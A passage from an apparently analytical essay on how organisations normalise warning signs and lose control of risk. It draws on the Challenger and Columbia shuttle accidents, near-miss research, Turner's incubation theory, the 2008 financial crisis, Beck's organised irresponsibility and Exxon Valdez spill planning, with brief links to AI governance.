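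A later study failed to reproduce the best-known experimental result. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2018), including Kay, repeated the experiment about God with 829 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Reminding people of their lack of control did not increase their belief. In the United States, people who generally felt less in control believed more strongly in a controlling God, but in the Netherlands they did not. The replication did not test faith in governments, so it makes that part of the theory less certain but does not refute it.

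Shepherd and Kay (2012) reported that people who felt an issue such as the economy was too complicated for them felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more to deal with the problem, and then avoided learning about the issue. If this happens with AI, people who find the technology bewildering may assume that regulators understand it and avoid learning about it themselves.

Many people trust regulators simply because they know little about them, or because the regulators have done well in the past. To show that a need for order causes this trust, researchers would have to make people feel less in control of something unrelated to AI, give them no new information about regulators, and find that they trusted regulators more. The failed replication suggests that any such effect would be small or hard to produce.

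### Resignation about AI

Some people recognise the risks of AI but do nothing because they think acting would make no difference. Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, interviewed 13 people from fields such as finance, technology and public administration. They expected to find denial. People in denial may blame the danger on a stigmatised group, trust their own ability to handle it, or compare it with a risk everybody accepts.

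A few participants were optimistic, and one said AI would mainly benefit his or her work. More often, Meier and colleagues heard what they call resigned acceptance. Participants talked about manipulation, lost privacy and lost jobs, but felt trapped and saw the rise of AI as inevitable, with one asking, "Why expend the effort?"

The participants also rated eight statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). They then read one of three fictional disasters: a blackout caused by an AI running the power grid, a bank algorithm that froze poor customers' accounts, or a huge leak of personal data. They rated the statements again, gave an interview, read a related newspaper headline, and rated them a third time. Their average ratings changed significantly on these four statements:

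| Statement | Before | After the story | After the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my well-being | 4.67 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| AI is good for humanity | 4.67 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| AI presents significant risks to privacy | 7.92 | 8.75 | 8.83 |
| Stricter regulations are necessary | 8.25 | 9.42 | 9.33 |

The first column shows that participants were worried about privacy and strongly in favour of regulation before they read anything, so most of them were not denying the risks. They also seem to have felt powerless as individuals while believing that governments could do something.

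The changes are much harder to interpret. Every story was a disaster, and there was no comparison group who read something neutral or cheerful. People who answer the same questions three times in one session may guess what the researchers hope to find, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. The averages do not fit 13 whole-number ratings, so one person's answers are apparently missing. Meier and colleagues chose the participants for convenience and did not link quotations to individuals, so the study cannot show how common resignation is, even among the 13. It also cannot show that feeling powerless caused anyone to stop thinking about AI. The study is useful mainly because it describes a reaction that a survey that only measured worry would miss.

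Resignation and denial both lead to inaction, but they are different beliefs. Someone in denial thinks the system is safe or under control, while someone who is resigned recognises that it may be neither. Resigned people can still underestimate their own influence. A single citizen is probably right that she cannot change the course of AI by herself, but a minister or senior engineer who says the same may be mistaken.

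Denial and resignation also call for different responses. Evidence of danger might change the mind of someone in denial, but a resigned person already accepts the danger, and more evidence may only make them feel more helpless. Evidence that some action has worked, such as the ban on CFCs, is more likely to help. However, the two are easy to confuse. An engineer who has given up raising a concern looks much like one who never had it, and colleagues may take her silence as a sign that all is well.

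## How organisations come to treat warning signs as normal

On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed by telephone whether it would be too cold to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a NASA official finally asked whether anyone had anything to add. Nobody spoke, although several engineers still objected to the launch. They later testified that their managers' authority had intimidated them, that they were used to letting managers decide, and that they lacked the figures to argue further. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

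By the time the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, NASA and its contractor had known for more than four years that hot gas was damaging the seals that failed, and had repeatedly decided to keep flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed those decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept as normal what was once a warning sign by its own standards.

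### The joints in the boosters

The shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, each built from steel segments stacked end to end. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) found that neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

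In 1977 Thiokol tested a casing by filling it with water under pressure. The joint was supposed to close more tightly, but it opened slightly, which loosened the grip on the rings. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable, and a Marshall memo of January 1978 warned that leaks could cause a catastrophic failure. Thiokol's engineers did not think the test proved there was a serious problem, and the design stayed the same.

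Vaughan found that once the shuttle was flying, the same five steps kept recurring. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officials acknowledged it as a problem, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When the boosters came back from flight 41-B in February 1984, for example, two joints had eroded primary rings, and Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. In March officials concluded that the damage need not delay future launches, accepted that some erosion might occur, and approved the next flight, which launched on 6 April.

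| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted that some erosion might occur |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Hot gas had passed primary rings and heated a secondary ring | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
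| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; its backup had lost 0.032 | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight |

The original standard for the space shuttle's booster seals allowed no erosion. By 1985, according to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reviewers were asking whether new damage fell within their "experience base", which included all the damage they had already accepted. A standard like this can loosen a great deal through small concessions. If reviewers accept 10 per cent more damage each time, the limit nearly doubles after seven reviews.

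Damage to the joints between segments, the type that failed on *Challenger*, became more frequent over time but not deeper. The first erosion, in 1981, was the deepest ever found on a primary ring in these joints. Only one of the first nine flights showed damage there, but six of the next 15 did, and some of the later damage was of new kinds, such as gas getting past a ring before it had sealed. Part of the increase had a known cause. Technicians checked the seals by pumping air into the joints, and from 1984 they used a higher pressure, which blew more holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the rings. Knowing this cause may have made the damage less alarming, but it did not protect the rings.

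### Why the warnings seemed minor

Vaughan's *System Effects* describes several ways the pattern of evidence reassured NASA's engineers. Clean flights often followed a flight with damage, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. The two flights after 41-D in 1984, for example, came back with undamaged rings. An unusual result could look like a freak event. The cold before flight 51-C was the worst in Florida's history, so engineers thought it unlikely to recur and did not hurry to study how cold affected the seals. When damage became common, its regularity suggested that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

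On the evening before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers had to argue against this accumulated reassurance. Thiokol first recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any previous flight. Mulloy objected that the company had accepted the seals for earlier flights and was proposing a new limit on the eve of a launch. The evidence for the limit was thin. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said he had no data to quantify the effect of cold, and one flight at 75°F had also let gas past its rings. But Thiokol's bench tests in 1985 had shown that a ring at 100°F kept contact with a moving metal surface, one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes.

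In effect, NASA was asking the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they would have had to prove that it was safe. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and a senior vice president told his colleagues to put on their management hats. The managers voted without the engineers, then returned to the call and recommended launching. When *Challenger* took off, its joints were at 31°F (−1°C).

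### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

Vaughan thinks the managers sincerely believed that the seals were safe, because years of properly conducted reviews had led them to that conclusion. In her view, two other explanations of the launch put too much weight on one evening. The first is that managers weighed the danger to the crew against the cost of delay and took the risk, which Barkett and colleagues call the "amoral calculator" model. The second is groupthink, in which members of a group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* describes groupthink as the dominant explanation until 1996.

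NASA did stop flying when it recognised a danger, which is good evidence for her view. It halted launches, sometimes for months, to repair faults such as a cracked fuel duct, even when it was short of time and money. These examples come mainly from the years before the *Columbia* accident, so they are weaker evidence about the managers of 1986. But those managers also seem to have thought the boosters were unusually reliable. Michael Weeks, who signed a waiver in 1983 that let the shuttle fly without a dependable backup seal, told the Rogers Commission that the boosters had been among the least worrisome parts of the programme.

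People who have just presided over a disaster have good reason to say they never saw it coming, so this testimony calls for some caution. The managers were also under pressure to keep to the schedule. Vaughan agrees that the pressure mattered, but thinks it mainly affected what seemed reasonable to them. NASA had developed what she calls a culture of production, in which a delay needed a strong justification and an ambiguous fault was not enough.

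*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, reports the Rogers Commission's conclusion that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The record fits better with managers who failed to recognise that the danger was out of control than with managers who knew and gambled. In December 1982 Marshall formally recorded that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, so the loss of one primary ring could destroy the shuttle. Yet several managers still believed that the backup would work in nearly all cases, and some documents still listed the joint as having a backup.

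### Secrecy that nobody intends

According to the Rogers Commission, the officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers still opposed it or how much damage earlier flights had suffered. Vaughan blames structural secrecy, in which division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from the people who need it, even though no one is hiding it.

The reviews after flight 51-C show how this can happen. On 8 February 1985, Thiokol gave managers at Marshall its most detailed analysis of the erosion so far, and mentioned for the first time that low temperatures made gas more likely to pass the rings. Thirteen days later, the top-level review received a single reference to the problem, which did not mention temperature and described the damage as acceptable because the rings were exposed to gas only briefly and each had a backup. Each level has to shorten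 what it passes up because nobody at the top could read everything, and engineers who have already judged a fault acceptable have little reason to take up a senior official's time with it.

Vaughan goes too far when she says that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion and its history. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told the Rogers Commission that if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a dependable backup, he would have insisted on a new design. However, structural secrecy would produce this kind of ignorance at the top. The Commission treated the ignorance as a failure of communication and blamed middle managers for not reporting upwards. If Vaughan is right, replacing those managers would not help much, because their successors would have to condense the same reports for the same busy officials.

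A separate safety office might have questioned the project's judgement, but it depended on the project for information and on NASA's management for money. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion the day before the launch.

### What 24 safe flights prove

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*'s last flight. This sounds like strong evidence of safety, but a short calculation shows how little it proves. Suppose every flight has the same probability *p* of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The probability that 24 flights in a row are safe is (1 − *p*)²⁴. The 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is the value of *p* at which such a run of luck would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

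(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

So the safe flights alone could not rule out an 11.7 per cent risk of disaster on each flight. The true risk was probably much lower, but people would need other evidence to know that.

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, found that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. But engineers at the company that made the main engines put the engines' chance of failure at 1 in 10,000.

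The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 per cent if the engineers were right and 99.98 per cent if the managers were right, so the record favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only about 1.3. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have raised the probability of the managers' estimate to only 56 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

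Other evidence supported the engineers. About 1 in 24 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets were uncrewed and that the probability of success on a crewed mission was necessarily close to 1. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

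The calculation also assumes that all flights are alike, but *Challenger*'s last flight was much colder than any before it. The Rogers Commission's records list each flight's joint temperature. Of the 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered, four had joints below 65°F, and all four showed heat damage in a joint between segments. Only three of the 19 warmer flights did. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 0.4 per cent chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones.

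This pattern disappears if one considers only the damaged flights, because three of the seven had joints at 70°F or above. The Rogers Commission drew one graph of the damaged flights alone and another that included the undamaged ones. Considering only the damaged flights is the same mistake the lift passenger makes when she considers only the trips on which she pressed the button. The undamaged flights provided the most useful warning, but only to someone who compared them with the damaged ones.

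### Learning the wrong lesson from near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. The system's survival is reassuring, but the failure of part of its protection is a warning. On flight 51-B, for example, the primary ring failed completely, but the backup ring held.

Near misses are more common than disasters, so anyone who counts them can discover a danger before it causes one. Suppose a primary ring fails on one shuttle flight in 20, and the backup then fails one time in five, so one flight in 100 ends in the loss of the shuttle. Over 24 flights, NASA would have a 79 per cent chance of seeing no disaster, but a 71 per cent chance of seeing at least one primary ring fail.

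Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to notice only the good outcome of a near-miss. Participants, including NASA staff, assessed the fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft who had cut corners under time pressure. In one version the mission succeeded, in another a design flaw made it fail, and in a third the flaw caused trouble but luck saved the mission. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, although he had made the same decisions as the manager whose mission failed.

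Dillon and Tinsley also had people decide whether to drive a rover across Mars in bad weather. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive, even though everyone was given the same odds of damage. This is better evidence of a mistake because people already knew the risk. When a risk is unknown, a safe journey can reasonably lower someone's estimate of it.

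In what psychologists call decisions from experience, people tend to act as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are, which may be another reason for complacency. In a study by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004), some people read the odds of two options, and others learned them by sampling the outcomes on a computer. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds accepted the certain loss, but most of those who sampled took the gamble.

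This happens partly because people see too few outcomes. Someone who samples the gamble seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the large loss. A manager who joined NASA in 1984 and watched a dozen safe launches was in a similar position, though a disaster was probably much less likely than the large loss in the gamble. The experiments involved small stakes and no colleagues or engineering reports, so they cannot show how much this tendency affected NASA. But they suggest that experience alone would have made its managers too confident, even without pressure to launch.

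Feynman noticed a similar error in how officials described the erosion. Gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail in a test, and officials called this a "safety factor of three". A bridge has a safety factor of three if it can carry three times its expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect it to crack and cannot predict how far the next crack will go.

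### Drifting towards a boundary nobody can see

NASA formally reviewed and documented each decision, but in many organisations practice moves away from the rules without any review. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a guide to research on industrial safety, describes a model that the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen published in 1997. In this model, an organisation has to stay within three boundaries. It will go bankrupt if it produces too little, exhaust its workers if it demands too much, and have accidents if it takes too many risks.

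Managers under competitive pressure look for savings, and workers look for easier ways of doing things. These changes make bankruptcy and exhaustion less likely, but they also tend to push the organisation towards the boundary of safe operation, even if nobody wants more risk. Managers and workers quickly notice savings in money and effort, but they usually learn where the safety boundary is only by crossing it, and it may move when equipment or conditions change.

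In 2012 the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* hit rocks off the Italian island of Giglio and 32 people died. Its captain had left the normal course to pass close to the shore and greet the islanders. According to a criminal complaint, the company had promoted such "salutes" as marketing, and the island's mayor had written to thank another of the company's captains for the spectacle. Every earlier salute had pleased the passengers and the islanders without showing how much room the ship had left.

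Rasmussen's model explains why the pressures on an organisation rarely cancel out, but it is hard to test. If nobody can locate the safety boundary before an accident, nobody can measure how close an organisation is to it. An organisation that has gone years without an accident might be well within the boundary or drifting towards it.

### *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the shuttle's left wing 81.9 seconds after launch. Sally Ride, a former astronaut who helped investigate both accidents, said she heard "echoes" of *Challenger*.

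The shuttle's specifications did not allow foam to hit it, but foam had damaged its heat-resistant tiles since the first flight, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance issue. Its engineers called such events "in-family", meaning they had seen them before. In October 2002 an unusually large piece of foam damaged one of the boosters. NASA gave the event a less serious classification than earlier ones, and postponed the deadline for a remedy until after *Columbia*'s flight.

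While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing. Managers told them to show that the pictures were a "mandatory need", which was almost impossible without the pictures. The engineers had to rely on a computer model of debris impacts, which they applied to an impact 400 times outside its validated limits. Managers took the result as reassurance, and an official who summarised it aloud at a meeting left out the uncertainties. Engineers had to prove danger with evidence that the organisation had not collected, as they had before *Challenger*'s launch.

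Vaughan had published her account of the normalisation of deviance seven years earlier, so having a name for the problem did not prevent it. But NASA had based its reforms on the Rogers Commission's findings rather than her diagnosis. The Commission mostly blamed flawed decisions and poor communication. NASA moved the responsible managers or let them retire early, improved its tracking of faults and brought astronauts into launch decisions. It also created a new safety office, but without the direct authority that the Commission had recommended. Budget cuts later undid some of the improvements, and Vaughan thinks the reforms themselves encouraged people to believe that NASA had solved the problem.

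The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adopted Vaughan's explanation. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Vaughan worked on the Board's staff and lists its chapter comparing the Challenger and Columbia accidents among her publications. NASA still found the diagnosis hard to use. After she explained it to a group of administrators, two of them asked her why replacing particular engineers was not the solution.

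The shuttle flew 22 more times before NASA retired it in 2011, with no further disasters. That is too few flights to tell whether the second set of reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights by 2003, and if the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 68 per cent.

### Would the warnings have stood out at the time?

Investigators know which fault caused an accident, so they can trace it back through the records and find a warning at each stage. The people who wrote those records had to deal with many faults on every flight, most of which caused no harm. Feynman compared flying with damaged seals to playing Russian roulette. The Board objected that a player knows the next shot may kill him, while NASA's staff did not see their decisions that way. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that departures from procedure may be as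 common before safe outcomes as before accidents.

The objection about hindsight is stronger for *Columbia* than for *Challenger*. The Board found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam. Before *Challenger*, engineers had already seen the danger in the joints and put their concerns in writing. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

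But a written warning doesn't prove that managers should have stopped flying, since other engineers may have written equally worried memos about parts that never failed. Investigators would have to examine all the faults that reviewers accepted, including the harmless ones, to see whether the dangerous ones looked different beforehand. NASA began something similar after *Columbia*, when a new engineering centre set out to recheck recurring faults that engineers had declared safe.

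Studying only accidents creates a problem similar to plotting only the damaged flights, because it doesn't show how often safe organisations ignore warning signs. The sociologist Barry Turner studied 85 accidents and disasters and found that each had followed a long period in which people ignored or misread signs of danger. If people in safe organisations do this too, the pattern is a poor predictor of disaster. Suppose one organisation in 100 is heading for disaster, and all of those tolerate faults, as do half of the safe ones. Learning that an organisation tolerates faults then raises its probability of disaster only from 1 to about 2 per cent.

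Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to AI laboratories, but accept that their cases don't show how often normalisation ends in failure, only how it works. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalisation in healthcare, aviation, rail, nuclear power, and oil and gas. The review makes it unlikely that NASA was unique, but if normalisation is so widespread, most organisations must go through it without a disaster. Accident studies are therefore good evidence that normalisation can hide a serious danger, but poor evidence that an organisation showing signs of it is in serious danger.

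### Telling learning from drift

Organisations sometimes relax a rule because they have found that it was too strict. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that when people depart from procedures they usually drift towards success, because they are learning to handle situations the rule-makers did not foresee. An organisation that treated every departure as a crisis would constantly raise false alarms, and would probably start to ignore them.

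NASA's work on the shuttle's main engines included both learning and drift. The engines failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. Engineers had built special test rigs to find out why parts failed and had corrected many of the faults. If the engines had not improved, the chance of three or fewer failures in the second half would have been only about 1 per cent.

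NASA also loosened its rule for certifying the engines' turbine blades. Originally, two samples had to run without failure for twice the certified time. When cracks appeared in some blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that the limit. It also stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a complete break. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow too slowly to endanger a flight, but nobody had shown this well enough to justify the change.

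The clearest difference between learning from a fault and coming to treat it as normal is whether the organisation can explain the fault well enough to predict what will happen next. The engineers had predicted at most 0.090 inches of erosion, but Flight 51-B then produced 0.171 inches, nearly twice as much. Mulloy explained that the prediction assumed the primary ring would seal, that this one never had, and that a stronger pressure check would detect such a ring in future. His explanation may have been correct, but Ride pointed out that a failed prediction for one kind of joint should have cast doubt on the prediction for the other. An organisation that was learning would have doubted the whole analysis until new tests supported it.

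Barkett and colleagues suggest that rules should change after new safety information if an organisation is learning, and after competitive events if it is drifting. One could check this by comparing the dates of a company's rule changes with those of its test results and its rivals' product launches. The comparison would be harder when a test result and a deadline arrive in the same week, as they often do. One could also check whether the organisation ever makes a rule stricter, because honest learning should sometimes reveal that a rule was too lax.

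Reviewers can guard against drift by comparing each result with the original standard as well as the last accepted one, to see the total change. They can also decide in advance which result would make them stop, and give someone outside the project the power to enforce that decision. NASA had a rule that looked similar, but Mulloy, who imposed it, could also waive it. The constraint he set in July 1985 was supposed to hold up launches until engineers had solved the seal problem or shown that it would not recur. He waived it for the next seven flights, the last of which was *Challenger*'s.

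## When no one can see the whole system or answer for it

The engineers who knew about the shuttle's damaged seals worked on the same programme as the managers who approved each launch. But when many organisations share a system, the people who see a warning may never meet the people who need it. Before the relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in 1979, much the same thing had happened at plants in Ohio and Switzerland. *On the Edge* (Marcus and Nichols, 1999) lists an "exact replica" of the events there, from which the Three Mile Island operators had learned nothing.

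### Disasters that incubate

Barry Turner found a long period of missed warnings before each disaster he studied. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he called this the incubation period, when events accumulate that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard. *Barry Turner*, a 2023 review of his work, describes six stages, which an imaginary theatre fire can illustrate.

| Stage | In the theatre |
|---|---|
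| 1. Normal starting point | Inspectors have passed the building, so everyone thinks it is safe |
| 2. Incubation period | Builders fit flammable panels, a caretaker locks a side door to keep out gatecrashers, and the fire brigade's floor plan goes out of date |
| 3. Precipitating event | Someone drops a cigarette |
| 4. Onset | The panels catch fire and the audience runs to the locked door |
| 5. Rescue and salvage | Firefighters break down the door, and other theatres hurriedly unlock theirs |
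| 6. Cultural readjustment | An inquiry reports, and the government bans the panels |

Turner thought the last mistake before a disaster was relatively unimportant, because one person's error can rarely do so much damage without time and the resources of large organisations. In the theatre, the builders, the caretaker and the fire brigade each contributed something small, and nobody had the job of putting the three facts together.

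Turner gave several reasons why people miss such events. They may hold rigid beliefs, concentrate on a minor problem that hides a bigger one, or ignore complaints from outsiders. A journalist had warned about the pesticide plant at Bhopal in India before it leaked gas in 1984 and killed thousands of people. Information may not reach those who could use it, and safety rules may be so out of date that nobody notices when people break them. People are also reluctant to fear the worst. Marcus and Nichols report that an internal examination at Bhopal found 50 defects and labelled them all "minor".

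If control means reliably achieving a goal, the theatre's owner had lost control of the audience's safety by the time the caretaker locked the door, and the fire only made the loss obvious. Lauder, who has written a book on Turner's theory, instead treats the precipitating event, here the fire, as the moment when control is lost.

Turner also observed that inquiries turn a confused problem into a well-defined one. Anyone who reads the report on the theatre sees the panels, the door and the floor plan together, which nobody did before the fire.

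### The 2008 financial crisis

In November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed the credit crunch coming. The British Academy held a meeting of economists, officials and bankers, and Besley and Hennessy (2009) replied on its behalf in *The Global Financial Crisis*. They wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had repeatedly warned that markets did not seem to reflect the risks properly, and the Bank of England had also published many warnings.

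Banks also employed many risk managers, reputedly 4,000 at one major British bank. But most risk calculations covered only one part of financial activity, such as a particular kind of loan, and left out the danger that came from how the parts fitted together.

Suppose three banks each have a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 125,000. If all three have lent against the same houses and would fail in the same housing crash, the chance is 1 in 50. Each bank's risk managers would correctly report 2 per cent in both cases.

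Sensible precautions can also make the whole system more dangerous. When a bank's assets lose value, it may sell some of them to protect itself. The sale lowers the price further, so other banks have to sell too. Each bank is following a reasonable rule, as the two booksellers were.

Safety engineers use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangers of this kind. Analysts map who controls what, and what feedback they receive, then ask which actions could be unsafe and why someone might take them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to systems that contain AI. It points out that a hierarchy of controls can create risk even when every component behaves as intended. But a map of the financial system would help only if somebody had the authority to act on it.

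Britain did have a committee for spotting such risks, staffed by the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority. Besley and Hennessy (2010), in *Financial and Economic Horizon-scanning*, a second letter to the Queen, quote a participant on why it failed. The Financial Services Authority had spent much of the decade on how firms conducted their business. The Bank had concentrated on monetary policy and cut back its work on financial stability, and the Treasury had not assembled an overall view. In 2005 the committee rehearsed a bank failure, but the government did not prioritise the necessary legislation.

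The figures officials watched were also reassuring. Inflation was low and stable, as the Bank's mandate required, and tax revenues were high. "Everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly," Besley and Hennessy wrote, but no single authority had jurisdiction over the resulting imbalances.

That conclusion was convenient for some of the people at the meeting, who included senior officials from the Treasury, the Bank and the Financial Services Authority, and an economist from Goldman Sachs. Besley sat on the Bank's interest-rate committee. He and Hennessy also gave the Queen a harsher explanation, that a generation of bankers had deceived themselves. A rival letter, Progressive Economics' *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009), blamed economists for becoming arrogant, narrow and closed-minded. All of these explanations could be true, because people who are sure that banks understand their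 own risks have little reason to ask who is watching the total risk.

It would also have been hard to act on the warnings. In 2003, analysts at the Ministry of Defence wrote that economic shocks were likely to do more damage as economies became more connected. They were right, but they could not say when a shock would come. If a minister had restricted lending that year, borrowers could have complained for five years about losses that seemed needless, and most people would probably have called the warning a false alarm.

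### Organised irresponsibility

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the term "organised irresponsibility" for arrangements in which everyone may do their own duty but nobody answers for the result. Galantino (2022), in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, explains it as a system in which people and organisations jointly produce risks and escape responsibility for them. Beck developed the idea in the 1980s to describe environmental hazards, and later applied it to global markets. No single participant can change a market's overall course, so it would be unfair to blame any one of them for the harm the market does.

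Pollution can cause harm that no one answers for, without anyone breaking the law. Suppose 100 factories each put one unit of waste into a river, as their permits allow, and the fish die when the total passes 60. Each owner can truthfully say that the fish would have died without their factory's waste, because the other 99 units were enough to kill them. Beck described everyone in this position as "cause and effect, and thus non-cause".

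A regulator with authority over the whole river could solve the problem by cutting each permit in half. So the number of polluters matters less than whether anyone has power over total pollution. Besley and Hennessy found that this kind of overall authority was also missing in 2008.

A system that no one can see whole or answer for can still work well, as Mueller argued about prices. But when something goes wrong, nobody has a duty to look for the fault or much reason to pay for the repair. Hanson's hope that people will fix failing organisations depends on those people bearing most of the losses themselves, but in the cases Beck described, the losses fall on others.

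Beck's claim is hard to test. In 2007 a fire at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin killed seven workers, and the trial revealed serious failings by particular individuals. That seems to count against Beck, since somebody had to answer for the harm. Galantino argues that blaming individuals excuses everyone else and preserves the myth that people can completely control a factory's hazards. This may be true, but if Beck's supporters can explain a conviction as easily as an acquittal, we cannot use trials to judge whether he was right.

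### Plans for show

An organisation may need to produce a plan for a disaster it cannot control. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". They persuade people that experts are in charge, but they have little basis in experience. One of his examples is the US Post Office's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war.

Clarke began this work after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. He recalls in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* that he went to the public library in Valdez, where the Alaska pipeline ends, and found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

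Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies that ran the pipeline, had a 248-page plan for spills, perhaps two-thirds of which was maps and lists of equipment. The plan's scenario for a spill of 8.4 million gallons, described in Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, was very different from what happened.

| | Alyeska's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Winds of 5 knots and waves under 2 feet | Calm at first, then winds of 70 miles an hour by the third day |
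| Floating barriers | On site within 5 hours | Around the ship after about 35 hours |
| Chemicals to disperse the oil | No estimate of the time needed | 4,000 gallons available, when the response needed nearly 500,000 |
| Coordination | Every agency knew its role | Agencies spent the first hours and days working out who was in charge |

Alyeska's planners expected to recover half the oil at sea and leave only about 5 per cent in the environment. According to Clarke, nobody had ever recovered even 20 per cent of a spill on open water. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them to a huge one.

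Alyeska's spill plan seems to have reassured the people who relied on it as well as the public. State regulators had thought about the danger enough to insist that the plan cover a large spill, but they then approved it. A Coast Guard vice-admiral who heard about the accident said it was impossible because "we have the perfect system". Alyeska had once employed a team solely to deal with spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the team other main duties.

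Clarke doubts that greed explains the poor planning, because the regulators accepted the plan too. He gives more weight to the complacency everyone shared after 12 years without a catastrophic spill. But he also reports that oil supplied 85 per cent of the state government's budget, so the regulators' employer had a large financial interest in believing the plan. It is hard to separate the two explanations using his evidence.

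Even an unrealistic plan may have some use, and Clarke thought parts of the Alaskan plans were sensible. Local fishers also showed that some protection was possible. When no agency would put barriers around the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay, they bought their own from as far away as Japan and kept the oil out. A full rehearsal in bad weather would have shown which parts of Alyeska's plan could work.

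Organisations can also write fantasy documents after a disaster. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that officials often produce "lessons learned" reports to prove they have done something. Such a report could appear to complete Turner's last stage while the next disaster incubates.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An outside regulator can catch mistakes that a company's own staff overlook, but only if it checks their work independently. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe.

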